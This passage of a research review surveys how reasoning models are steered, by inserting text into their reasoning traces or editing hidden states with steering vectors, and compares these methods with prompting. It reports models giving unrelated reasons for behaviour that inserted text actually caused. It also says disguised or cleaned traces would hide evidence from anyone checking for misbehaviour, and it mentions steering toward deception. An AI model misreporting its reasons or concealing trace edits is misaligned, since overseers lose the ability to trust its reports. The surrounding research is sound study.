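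The same experiments showed that inserting a safety instruction into the reasoning can make a model worse at mathematics, which the 2025 paper had not found, and that the size of the drop depends on the model. When Li, Lin and colleagues reproduced Thinking Intervention for safety, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 46.4%, while R1-Qwen-32B's fell only from 92.0% to 89.4%. With ThinkPilot's openings, both models kept their mathematical ability and refused more unsafe requests than with a plain prompt.

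Some behaviours were also easier to control than others. In R1-Qwen-7B, openings meant to encourage or discourage planning succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 70% for managing uncertainty. Three language models judged success by majority vote, and their agreement was only moderate. A limitation of all these openings is that their text stays the same however the reasoning develops.

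### A second model that steers each step

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to add text to the reasoning as it develops. After each paragraph of the trace, this controller reads the reasoning so far and the remaining share of the token budget. It picks one of seven strategies, including planning, checking and concluding, and writes a few words to open the next paragraph, such as "Wait, let me verify" for checking. The reasoning model continues from there.

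To train the controller, the researchers took thousands of DeepSeek-R1 traces and had another model label the strategy and opening phrase of each paragraph. The controller first learned to imitate these choices. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward R for each problem:

R = 1 + α·min(b, 0), if the answer is correct

R = −α·|b|, if the answer is wrong

where b is the fraction of the budget left, negative if the model overspent, and α was 0.5. A correct answer that ran 20% over budget earned 0.9, while a wrong answer with 40% of the budget unused earned −0.2. The second rule stops the controller from saving tokens by giving up early on hard problems.

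Here are the results for R1-Qwen-7B, including a prompt that asked the model to keep each reasoning step to a few words:

| Test | Unguided | Prompt for short steps | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% (4,339 tokens) | 78.6% (1,650) | 85.2% (1,866) |
| AIME 2024 | 51.3% (13,031) | 46.0% (11,427) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.9% (8,422) | 36.7% (5,402) | 46.8% (4,404) |

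The controller improved results on the two harder tests with far fewer tokens, but lowered accuracy on the easier one. AIME has only 30 problems and the model tried each five times, so the gain there was 13 more correct answers out of 150. The controller learned only from mathematics, but it also helped with the science questions in GPQA. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, it used 20% to 37% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.7 points on all five tests.

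The controller was a better way to shorten reasoning than the prompt in most of these comparisons, though they compared a trained model with a single fixed prompt. The controller's choice of phrases and strategies also affected accuracy. In a version without reinforcement learning, replacing its phrases with the most common phrase for each strategy lowered AIME accuracy from 56.7% to 49.3% at one budget. Picking strategies at random lowered it to 41.3% and used more tokens.

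Xia and colleagues tested reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters. Total computation, including the controller's, fell by about a quarter for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but hardly at all for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They measured accuracy and length, so it remains unknown whether such a controller could enforce a user's rule about format or language.

### When models reason past the text

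Reasoning models often ignore text in their own traces, even when it would help. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) inserted mathematical hints when Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking got stuck on competition problems. In early runs, the model either stopped reasoning at once or began its next paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "But" and returned to its own approach.

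To prevent this, the researchers rewrote each hint in the model's own style, opened it by saying that the reasoning was unfinished, and usually ended it with questions for the model to work through. For the next 200 tokens, they also blocked the closing marker and a list of words such as "Wait" and "Actually". If the model still made no progress, the next hint revealed more, and could go as far as carrying out the step the model was stuck on.

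The model solved 768 of the 2,500 problems without hints and another 1,362 with them. On the other 370, it ignored or contradicted every hint until the budget ran out. Supplying the missing step therefore doesn't guarantee success, although these were difficult proofs and calculations, which are harder than following a rule about commas.

One possible explanation is that models recognise the text as foreign. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little support for this in four open models. Without a warning about possible changes, the models did no better than chance at noticing them, and a warning usually helped only modestly. Irrelevant sentences were the easiest to locate, and models told that one had been inserted found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. These results don't rule out that unfamiliar text is easier to overrule,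 because a model can return to its own line of thought without noticing the interruption.

The final answer can also depart from the inserted text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists with one near-certain entry, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and opened the trace with a reason to leave that entry out. Qwen3-235B went from including the entry over 99% of the time to between 7% and 8%. DeepSeek-R1 still included it 26% of the time when the reason was extreme (hatred of humans) and 44% when it was mild. These figures don't show whether the models departed from the inserted reason within the trace or only in the answer. Kariyappa and Suh's access code example shows that a model can depart only in the answer, since theirs stated the rule in its trace and then broke it.

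### What an edited trace can hide

Inserted text also affects how a model explains its behaviour. The models in Hao and colleagues' study described leaving the entry out as the user's wish when the hint appeared in the user's message, but as their own decision when the same hint appeared in the trace. Asked afterwards why the entry was missing, they usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a variety of fields. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the extreme reason in 5.1% of cases and the mild one in 35.3%, compared with 17.9% and 70.9% for Qwen3-235B.

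A developer who inserts a sentence into a model's reasoning can keep a record of it, but other readers of the trace may take it for the model's own. The techniques that make models accept a hint increase this risk. Mahdavi and colleagues disguised hints as the model's own thoughts, suppressed the words it would have used to object, and deleted the failed attempts. This suited their purpose of producing clean examples to train another model, but it would remove evidence that someone checking the trace for misbehaviour needs.

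An experiment with hints in prompts suggests that deleting an inserted sentence afterwards doesn't necessarily remove its influence. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first part of each trace. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had shaped many small steps in the reasoning, which still led toward the wrong answer after the hint was removed.

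## How are hidden states edited to control reasoning?

Researchers usually edit hidden states by adding a steering vector, which they build by comparing hidden states with and without a behaviour. They have used steering vectors to make reasoning models backtrack more or less often and to shorten reasoning, often by a fifth to a third. None of the studies described here used them to make a trace obey an exact rule, such as a ban on commas.

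### From labelled traces to a steering vector

The standard recipe is called difference of means:

1. **Collect traces.** Run the model on a few hundred problems and save what it writes.
2. **Label them.** Mark each place where the behaviour occurs, using keywords or a second language model.
3. **Average.** At one layer, average the hidden states at the marked places, then average those at places without the behaviour.
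4. **Subtract** the second average from the first.
5. **Rescale** the result to a standard length.
6. **Choose a layer and a strength** by trying several on separate problems.
7. **Add** the vector, multiplied by the strength, to the hidden states at that layer while the model writes.

In a toy model with three numbers per hidden state, the hidden states just before two backtracking sentences are (4, 3, 2) and (2, 5, 4), which average (3, 4, 3). Before two ordinary sentences they are (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −2), which average (1, 0, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 4, 4), which has length √(4 + 16 + 16) = 6. The average of all four states is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Halving the difference to match that length gives the steering vector v = (1, 2, 2).

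Adding v at strength 1 to the ordinary state (2, −1, 0) gives (3, 1, 2), which is closer to the backtracking average. Adding v at strength −1 to the backtracking state (4, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 0), which is closer to the ordinary average.

Each hidden state also reflects the problem, the position in the trace and the latest word. Averaging over many examples should cancel these influences and leave the part that reflects the behaviour, but it can't cancel anything that regularly accompanies the behaviour, such as harder problems or later positions.

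### Backtracking and uncertainty

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to three distilled reasoning models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on traces from the larger R1. The models worked through 500 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. GPT-4o split their reasoning traces into passages and labelled each one as restating the task, deducing, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking.

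For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the hidden states of up to ten tokens per passage. These included the token just before the passage, where the model may already be shifting toward the behaviour. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset and rescaled the result to the length of the average hidden state, as in the toy example.

To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities:

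ΔL ≈ v · ∂L/∂h

Here L measures the change in the model's predictions, and ∂L/∂h is the rate at which L changes with the hidden state h. This estimate avoids a separate run for every layer. They chose the layer with the largest estimated effect but excluded early layers, where the vectors mostly resembled particular words. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this was layer 12 for all four behaviours they steered.

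On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced all three. Venhoff and colleagues plot the changes as shares of tokens and call the reductions significant. The evaluation measured how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the answers were correct. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately, so steering one behaviour may partly change the other.

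Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, give figures for backtracking in the same 8-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They counted the share of words in the trace that were "wait" or "hmm". The columns compare vectors built from hidden states at two places:

| Strength | Measured about 12 tokens before backtracking | Measured where backtracking starts |
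|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| 12 | 52.4% | 10.3% |
| 15 | 19.4% | 1.5% |

At strength 4, the better vector tripled the usual share of the words "wait" and "hmm", which could reflect real extra backtracking. At strength 12, these words made up more than half of the text, so it can hardly contain useful reasoning. The strength that produces the most of these words is therefore not the best one to use.

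When Ward and colleagues converted the vector directly into token scores, it gave no significant boost to "wait" or "but", so it must have acted through later layers rather than by directly making those words likelier. Random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, though much less than the vector did. Steering studies need this comparison with noise because some behaviours increase whenever an edit disturbs the model.

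### Pace and length

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) started by comparing the opening words of short and long reasoning traces. On 500 mathematics problems, the 100 shortest responses from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 262.5 tokens and usually began with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and began with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the model to begin with "To" made its responses 5.4 times shorter, but it kept only 60% of its original accuracy on hard tasks.

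The forced opening gave the researchers a fast and a slow trace for the same problem. They kept the first part of each trace and took the hidden state at its last token. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired states, rather than averaging them, to find the direction along which the differences varied most. They added this direction to the hidden state of every response token at several layers.

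Positive strengths produced direct derivations, and negative ones produced more checking and backtracking. Across the models and tests, accuracy rose by an average of 0.51 percentage points at a strength of −2, 1.46 at −4 and 1.17 at −6, so slowing the model further did not always help more.

Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit within a single trace. They compared the next-token predictions of early layers with those of the final layer and treated a large difference as a sign of difficulty. Speeding up reasoning on easy passages and slowing it down on hard ones raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% and reduced token use by 8.6%.

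The length of a model's reasoning may be roughly set before the model writes anything. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that directions controlling this length are present in the hidden states once the model has read the question.

Another way to control length is to steer the model toward the end of its reasoning. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, recorded the hidden state just before each numbered step and just before the final answer. For each problem, they averaged the differences between the final state and the earlier ones. Adding the resulting vector shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it made the reasoning longer.

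Accuracy changed by about 1% at strengths up to 0.4. Fewer than 1% of outputs looped at strengths up to 0.5, but from about 0.8 the model began repeating steps without making progress, which made outputs longer without adding reasoning. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) excludes failed traces from its length measurements and reports the failure rate separately, because steering toward verbosity can cause unusually long failures.

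Sun and colleagues derived these directions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model prompted to number its steps while solving school math problems. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about reasoning models.

They also used the hidden states to decide when to steer. A classifier predicted which solutions would fail. Prolonging the reasoning only in the roughly 12% it flagged raised accuracy by 0.76 points, compared with 0.38 to 0.45 when they prolonged every solution. In another version, the program steered the model back toward the average path of correct solutions whenever its hidden states moved too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems but barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer.

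Developers can also train the effect of a vector into the model. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the effect of steering toward a halt. On 24 problems, the model with the adapter used 25% fewer reasoning tokens, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.2%. With this method, developers don't need to edit hidden states on every run, but they can no longer adjust the steering strength.

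### Unneeded checking

Many methods try to control reflection, the passages in which a model rechecks or revises its work. The usual approach computes a direction by subtracting the mean hidden state of other passages from that of reflective ones. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection Steering* that this direction also captures differences in content, position and trace length. Removing all of it may therefore weaken useful reasoning.

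They used PCA to remove noise from the direction, then projected out the component along the average hidden state, which they used as a rough stand-in for general reasoning. They then tested edits to one layer at a time on a small set of problems and kept only the layers where stronger edits steadily reduced reflection without breaking the output.

The edit itself also differs from adding a vector:

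h′ = h − (1 − α)(d · h)d

Here d is the cleaned direction, rescaled to length 1, and d · h measures how much of it the hidden state h contains. At α = 1 the edit changes nothing, and at α = 0 it removes that component completely. For example, suppose d is the toy vector (1, 2, 2) rescaled to length 1. The ordinary state (2, −1, 0) contains none of this direction, so the edit does not change it. The backtracking state (4, 3, 2) contains 4.67 units, and α = 0.7 removes 30% of them, which gives about (3.5, 2.1, 1.1). Subtracting a fixed vector would have moved both states by the same amount.

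Hu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics (MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond):

| Model | Test | Fewer reasoning tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | 21.8% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | 21.0% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 6.6% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 9.6% | −1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 26.4% | −0.8 |
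| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 15.8% | −2.1 |

The average saving was 16.9%. Accuracy fell in all six cases, usually only slightly. MATH-500 was also the source of the examples used to build the direction, but the saving was similar, at 21.0%, on 500 new mathematics problems. Accuracy on these problems fell by 0.6 points, and the researchers could not rule out a loss above their preset limit of one point.

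Cleaning the direction with the projection step weakened the edit's effect. Without that step, the 30-billion-parameter model used 43.4% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond instead of 20.9% fewer, but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%, or seven questions out of 198. Adding a fixed vector at the chosen layers increased token use by 27.8%, although adding vectors has shortened reasoning in several other studies.

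*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) built its steering vector from a single trace. It used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in text and the other rebuilds the state from that description. The first model described the hidden state at 35 points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to start a paragraph of doubt. Vitenko then replaced each description's prediction of what would come next with a fixed sentence about continuing the solution. The second model rebuilt the hidden state from the original and edited descriptions. The difference between the two rebuilt states gave a direction for each edit, and the average of these directions was the steering vector.

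The program adds this vector at paragraph breaks in the trace, starting from token 256. On MATH-500, it cut total output by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. An ordinary difference-of-means vector, built from 297 traces, cut output by 20.1% and accuracy by 1.45 points. The new vector reduced both by more, so these figures don't show that it is the better choice.

The difference was clearer in a separate test on 150 questions, nearly all grade-school mathematics. Both vectors removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, but Vitenko's vector cut the median reasoning length by 55%, compared with 27% for the ordinary vector. Counting words like "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure how much a model reasons.

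Strengths can't be compared between these studies. In Vitenko's study, a strength of 1 adds a vector with the same magnitude as the hidden state, while in Hu and colleagues' study it means no edit.

### Choosing where to measure

Ward and colleagues got a stronger vector by measuring hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the previous sentence. These earlier states may contain more of what led the model to write "Wait", while the hidden state at "Wait" itself may mostly reflect that word and what follows.

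Labels can also mark the wrong places. SEAL (2025) labels any paragraph containing a word such as "wait" or "verify" as reflection or a change of approach. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked 541 such points in traces from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had the model continue ten times from each point and counted how often the labelled behaviour returned.

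On average, it returned 16.7% of the time. At 54% of the points, it never returned in any of the ten continuations. It returned in at least eight of the ten at only 36 points, so the other 93.3% failed the researchers' test of stability.

Zhuang and colleagues describe a hidden state at one of these points as

h = zδ + μ + ε

where δ is the direction for the behaviour, μ reflects the problem and context, and ε is noise. The number z is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 if it isn't. If z is 1 at only a sixth of the points, their average contains only a sixth of δ. Making the final vector longer doesn't help, because that enlarges everything else in it too. Among the 36 stable points, the average rate of return was about 90%, so the signal was about 5.4 times as strong.

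With a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, the vector from all 541 points gave 42.6% accuracy on MATH-500, and the vector from the 36 stable points gave 49.6%. Five vectors, each built from 36 randomly chosen points, averaged 42.5%, so using fewer points did not by itself improve accuracy.

The random samples also suggest that noise was not the main problem, since vectors from 36 random points did no worse than the one from all 541. μ is a more likely cause. Keywords tend to appear at harder or more uncertain moments, and averaging more points does not remove that difference. The difference matters less when a larger share of the points are real reflection.

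With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the complete method reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for SEAL and 60.8% without steering. The token limit probably explains much of the gain over the unsteered model, whose accuracy was 18.2% at 1,024 tokens, because any method that shortens reasoning lets the model finish more answers under a tight limit. The gain over SEAL is better evidence that the choice of points helps, since both methods left about the same number of reflection words.

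Keyword labels can be more reliable than this. In Vitenko's traces from Qwen3-1.7B, 96.5% of new continuations from just before a paragraph starting with "Wait" expressed doubt again. The higher reliability could be due to the different model or to the labeling rule, which was stricter than looking for any of several words anywhere in a paragraph. Hu and colleagues prompted their 30-billion-parameter model either to reflect or to commit to its answer, instead of using keywords. They used keyword rules for their other two models because prompts had less effect on those models' reasoning.

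Researchers have not settled on a best layer either. Ward and colleagues had most success around layer 10 of 32, while Zhuang and colleagues and Vitenko worked at layer 20 of 28. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) suggest why more than one depth could work. They converted hidden states from each layer of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model into likely words. Layers 8 to 15 contained a direction whose words included "detailed" at one end and "concise" at the other. Words like "but" and "so" became prominent in layers 16 to 21, and "Wait" became more prominent after that. An edit at layer 10 would affect how much the model is inclined to think, and an edit at layer 20 would affect whether it reconsiders or continues.

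### From chat models to reasoning models

Much of the research on activation steering uses ordinary chat models, and its results may not hold for reasoning models. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, tested this with 470 questions designed to trigger human-like errors, such as base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is). They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on the hidden states and used its learned direction as the steering vector.

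On the three question types where the models were most vulnerable, the chat model's rate of biased answers changed steadily with steering strength, between 31% and 69% (37.5 points before rounding). The reasoning model's rate varied by only 5 points at the reported layer and did not rise or fall steadily with strength. Steering was tried at four layers, including the one where the classifier worked best.

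The classifier could still tell the two kinds of hidden state apart in the reasoning model, so a direction that distinguishes hidden states doesn't necessarily control the model's behaviour. Conversely, Ward and colleagues' vector caused backtracking, but its presence in a hidden state was a poor sign that the model was about to backtrack. These findings also weaken the case for applying Sun and colleagues' results to reasoning models. A classifier trained on the distilled model's hidden states recognised when a final answer was approaching in the chat model with 98% accuracy, but that doesn't show that the same edit would shorten the distilled model's reasoning.

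Venhoff and colleagues and Ward and colleagues both controlled backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the model is not generally resistant to steering. The failure may be specific to this bias, the classifier's direction or the strengths tried. Liu and Sreedhar say that better-calibrated or changing edits might still work. A long trace also gives the model a chance to correct an early bias, though they did not show that this happened.

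Ward and colleagues found evidence that reasoning training can connect an existing direction in the hidden states to a new behaviour. They built a second backtracking vector from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which the distilled reasoning model was made, as it processed the same traces. This vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the original did, but neither vector produced any backtracking in the base model.

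Transfer between reasoning models has worked better. Zhuang and colleagues' vectors also worked in two other 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models with the same architecture, raising accuracy from 66.2% to 81.6% in one and from 72.6% to 81.2% in the other. Vitenko transferred a vector from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models by fitting a linear map from the small model's hidden states to those of each larger model. With its strength tuned for each model, the vector shortened output by 30% to 35% on ordinary mathematics problems, even in a model with 235 billion parameters. But accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points across the four model sizes.

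An edit that works on a chat model is worth trying on a reasoning model, but its direction, layer and strength all need testing again.

### Tendencies and exact rules

These vectors control, for example, how often a model backtracks, how long it reasons or how carefully it takes each step. *RealControlBench* (2026) lists similar targets in other recent work, including how much a model cross-checks or gives examples. It also lists a system that chooses a combination of vectors for each problem.

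An early test by Vitenko comes closest to enforcing an exact rule. Steering at every paragraph break removed 99% to 100% of the paragraphs that opened with an English expression of doubt, and the effect lasted from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. But the steering vector was built to suppress that one habit, and in one example the model kept checking its work without using any of the listed words.

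Little work has tested whether a vector can make a reasoning trace follow a rule chosen by the user, such as writing in capitals, numbering sentences or using Spanish. *The First Few Tokens Matter* succeeded with these rules by banning or supplying the opening tokens of the trace. Zhu and Zhu steered format with a vector, but in the final answer.

Adding the same vector throughout a trace probably won't reliably enforce some instructions. Removing 90% of the commas isn't enough to satisfy a ban on them. Numbering every sentence requires the model to keep count, and a constant vector contains no information about which number comes next.

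## Which method controls behaviour better when both are tested?

Prompting usually controls behaviour better than a simple steering vector when researchers test both on the same model. Steering has matched or beaten prompts in some tests of personality traits and safety, and when researchers trained the hidden-state edit to imitate a prompt. Using both gives the best results on formatting rules. Most of this evidence comes from chat models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and very little comes from reasoning models.

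### AxBench, where prompts came first

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same task. The model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated request. The researchers tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neither of which is a reasoning model. They used ten requests per concept and limited answers to 128 tokens.

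A grader model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for responding to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the combined score is 0, so an answer that talks only about the bridge and ignores the request gets 0.

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which went before the request. Steering got more tuning. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the requests and used the best one on the other half. These are the scores at layer 20 of each model:

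| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Vector trained for the task (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.091 | 0.108 |

Prompting scored much higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, but the trained vector's score, averaged over the two layers in each model, was not much higher. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in this result suggests that steering will match prompting just because models get larger.

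Directions that recognised a concept well were often poor at producing it. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could tell texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. The difference-of-means direction ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. The linear classifier did equally well, but both steered far less well than prompts. With every vector, raising the strength to get more of the concept made the answers less relevant to the request.

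Steering performed poorly partly because of bad labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks hidden states down into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Wu and colleagues used descriptions of these features written by a language model, and a feature with the wrong description will fail a test of that description even if it steers well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled Gemma-2-9B's features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

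Steering with the relabelled features came close to the LoRA score, but LoRA scored only about 0.6 on this model, so this is a weaker result than the paper's full title suggests. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long description, and it stayed ahead. Steering and prompting scored nearly the same for including the concept, so the rest of prompting's lead must come from relevance and fluency. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

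They also argue that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train chat models to follow prompts. This helps explain the result, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair to someone choosing a method. The grader is a more serious problem, because it sometimes gave answers no points for the concept even when they clearly discussed it.

### Training an edit to imitate a prompt

The best results for steering on AxBench come from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who began by measuring what a prompt does to hidden states. They had a model write a response under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the same response through the model twice, with and without the instruction, and subtracted:

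Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of the response's i-th token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction affected some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector αv to every token's hidden state.

Their method, called prompt steering replacement, calculates a separate strength for each token from its own hidden state:

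h′ = h + α λ(h) v

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The vector w and the number b, which are learned along with the steering vector v, determine how suitable a token is for steering. If w·h + b is negative, λ is 0 and the token is unchanged.

In a toy model, let v = (0, 1, 0), α = 2, w = (1, 0, 0) and b = −0.5. For the hidden state (0.4, −1.1, 0.7), w·h + b is −0.1, so the edit does nothing. For (1.5, −1.1, 0.7), w·h + b is 1, so the edit adds 2 to the second number and gives (1.5, 0.9, 0.7). Ordinary steering at the same strength would change both hidden states.

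Heyman and Vandeputte trained v, w and b so that the edited hidden states matched those under the instruction. Where they could, they used only coherent responses in which the instruction had worked. The edit could therefore learn from the prompt's successes without its failures, which is how it might control behaviour better than the prompt. They tried editing one layer and all layers.

They first tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) in three chat models. An automated pipeline had written five instructions per trait, and nobody optimised them further. A grader scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted each steering method until its text was as coherent as the prompted text, which makes these scores directly comparable:

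| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to imitate, equal strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained to imitate, token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to imitate, equal strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate, token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

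The full method beat prompting in all three models, though only clearly in Qwen. Editing every layer made a bigger difference than the token-specific strength, which is the paper's main idea. The token-specific strength added about 15 points on average when only one layer was edited, but less than one point when all layers were edited.

On AxBench, the full method scored higher than prompting on both Gemma-2-9B (1.120 versus 1.075) and Gemma-2-2B (0.871 versus 0.731). The token-specific strength did help here, since the version with equal strength at all layers scored lower, at 1.053 and 0.783 respectively. HyperSteer, an earlier method in which a second network generates the edit from a written instruction, had already reached 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B.

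These results contradict AxBench's finding that prompting beats every steering method, but the edit's lead on the larger model is only 0.045 on a two-point scale. On the smaller model, the edit made answers noticeably less relevant. The edit also had the advantage of training on 72 of AxBench's example answers per concept, which a stronger model had written, while the prompt contained only an instruction. Including several of those answers in the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

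The choice of vector also matters. When added with equal strength at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means vector scored 0.322 and a vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 0.903. The operation was the same, so much of the difference-of-means vector's weakness on AxBench came from its direction.

### Formatting rules

A rule such as "answer in JSON" is a harder test for steering than a trait, because a program checks whether the response meets it exactly. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, built vectors from pairs of requests that differed only in whether they contained a formatting instruction. Their strength also varied between tokens, but for a different purpose:

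c = z̄ − u·h

Here u is the direction rescaled to length 1, u·h is the amount of it already in the hidden state, and z̄ is the average amount in requests that contain the instruction. After the edit, every token has the same amount of the direction.

Stolfo and colleagues tested steering on four chat models. Without a written instruction, the models met the formatting rules about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. Adding steering to a written instruction produced a statistically significant improvement in only one of the four models.

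Heyman and Vandeputte ran their method on the same tests, which come from IFEval. They found that training the edit to reproduce the prompted text usually worked better here than matching hidden states. The table gives compliance rates in per cent, with coherence scores out of 100 in brackets:

| Model | Written instruction | Token-specific steering, all layers | Instruction plus token-specific steering, one layer |
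|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 (84.6) | 69.0 (85.4) | 89.8 (82.2) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 (88.6) | 68.7 (90.6) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 (81.5) | 61.1 (84.1) | 85.5 (75.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 (94.8) | 71.9 (82.3) | 93.1 (94.6) |

Steering alone did worse than the written instruction in three of the four models, although two of the differences were small. In the fourth, Gemma-2-2B, it did slightly better. Five of the rule types include a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections. A vector built for "multiple sections" can't specify three sections in one response and five in another. Without those five types, steering at all layers beat the written instruction in three of the four models.

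On average, using both methods raised compliance by about 16 points over the instruction alone and lowered coherence by about 3. Mistral-7B lost the most coherence, 6 points.

Combining the two methods has an advantage because it supplies the rule twice, once in words and once in the hidden states. A fairer comparison would be with a prompt that repeats the instruction. In the Thinking Intervention experiments on IFEval, adding a reminder to the prompt raised compliance by about 4 points on average. Those experiments used different models and a stricter score, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone probably doesn't explain a 16-point gain.

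Zhu and Zhu compared brief steering, sometimes of a single token, with prompting across four models and five tasks. At the same degree of control, brief steering often preserved more of the model's general ability than steering every token did. Its balance of control and ability was competitive with that of prompting, and better in some settings. How long the steering lasts can therefore also change the result of a comparison.

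### Personality traits, roles and named people

How well steering compares with prompting also depends on the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, by having it answer individual questions. Their prompt was a fixed line of the form "You are", followed by a description, and they did not optimise it. They added a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly each answer showed the behaviour:

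| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Roles, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

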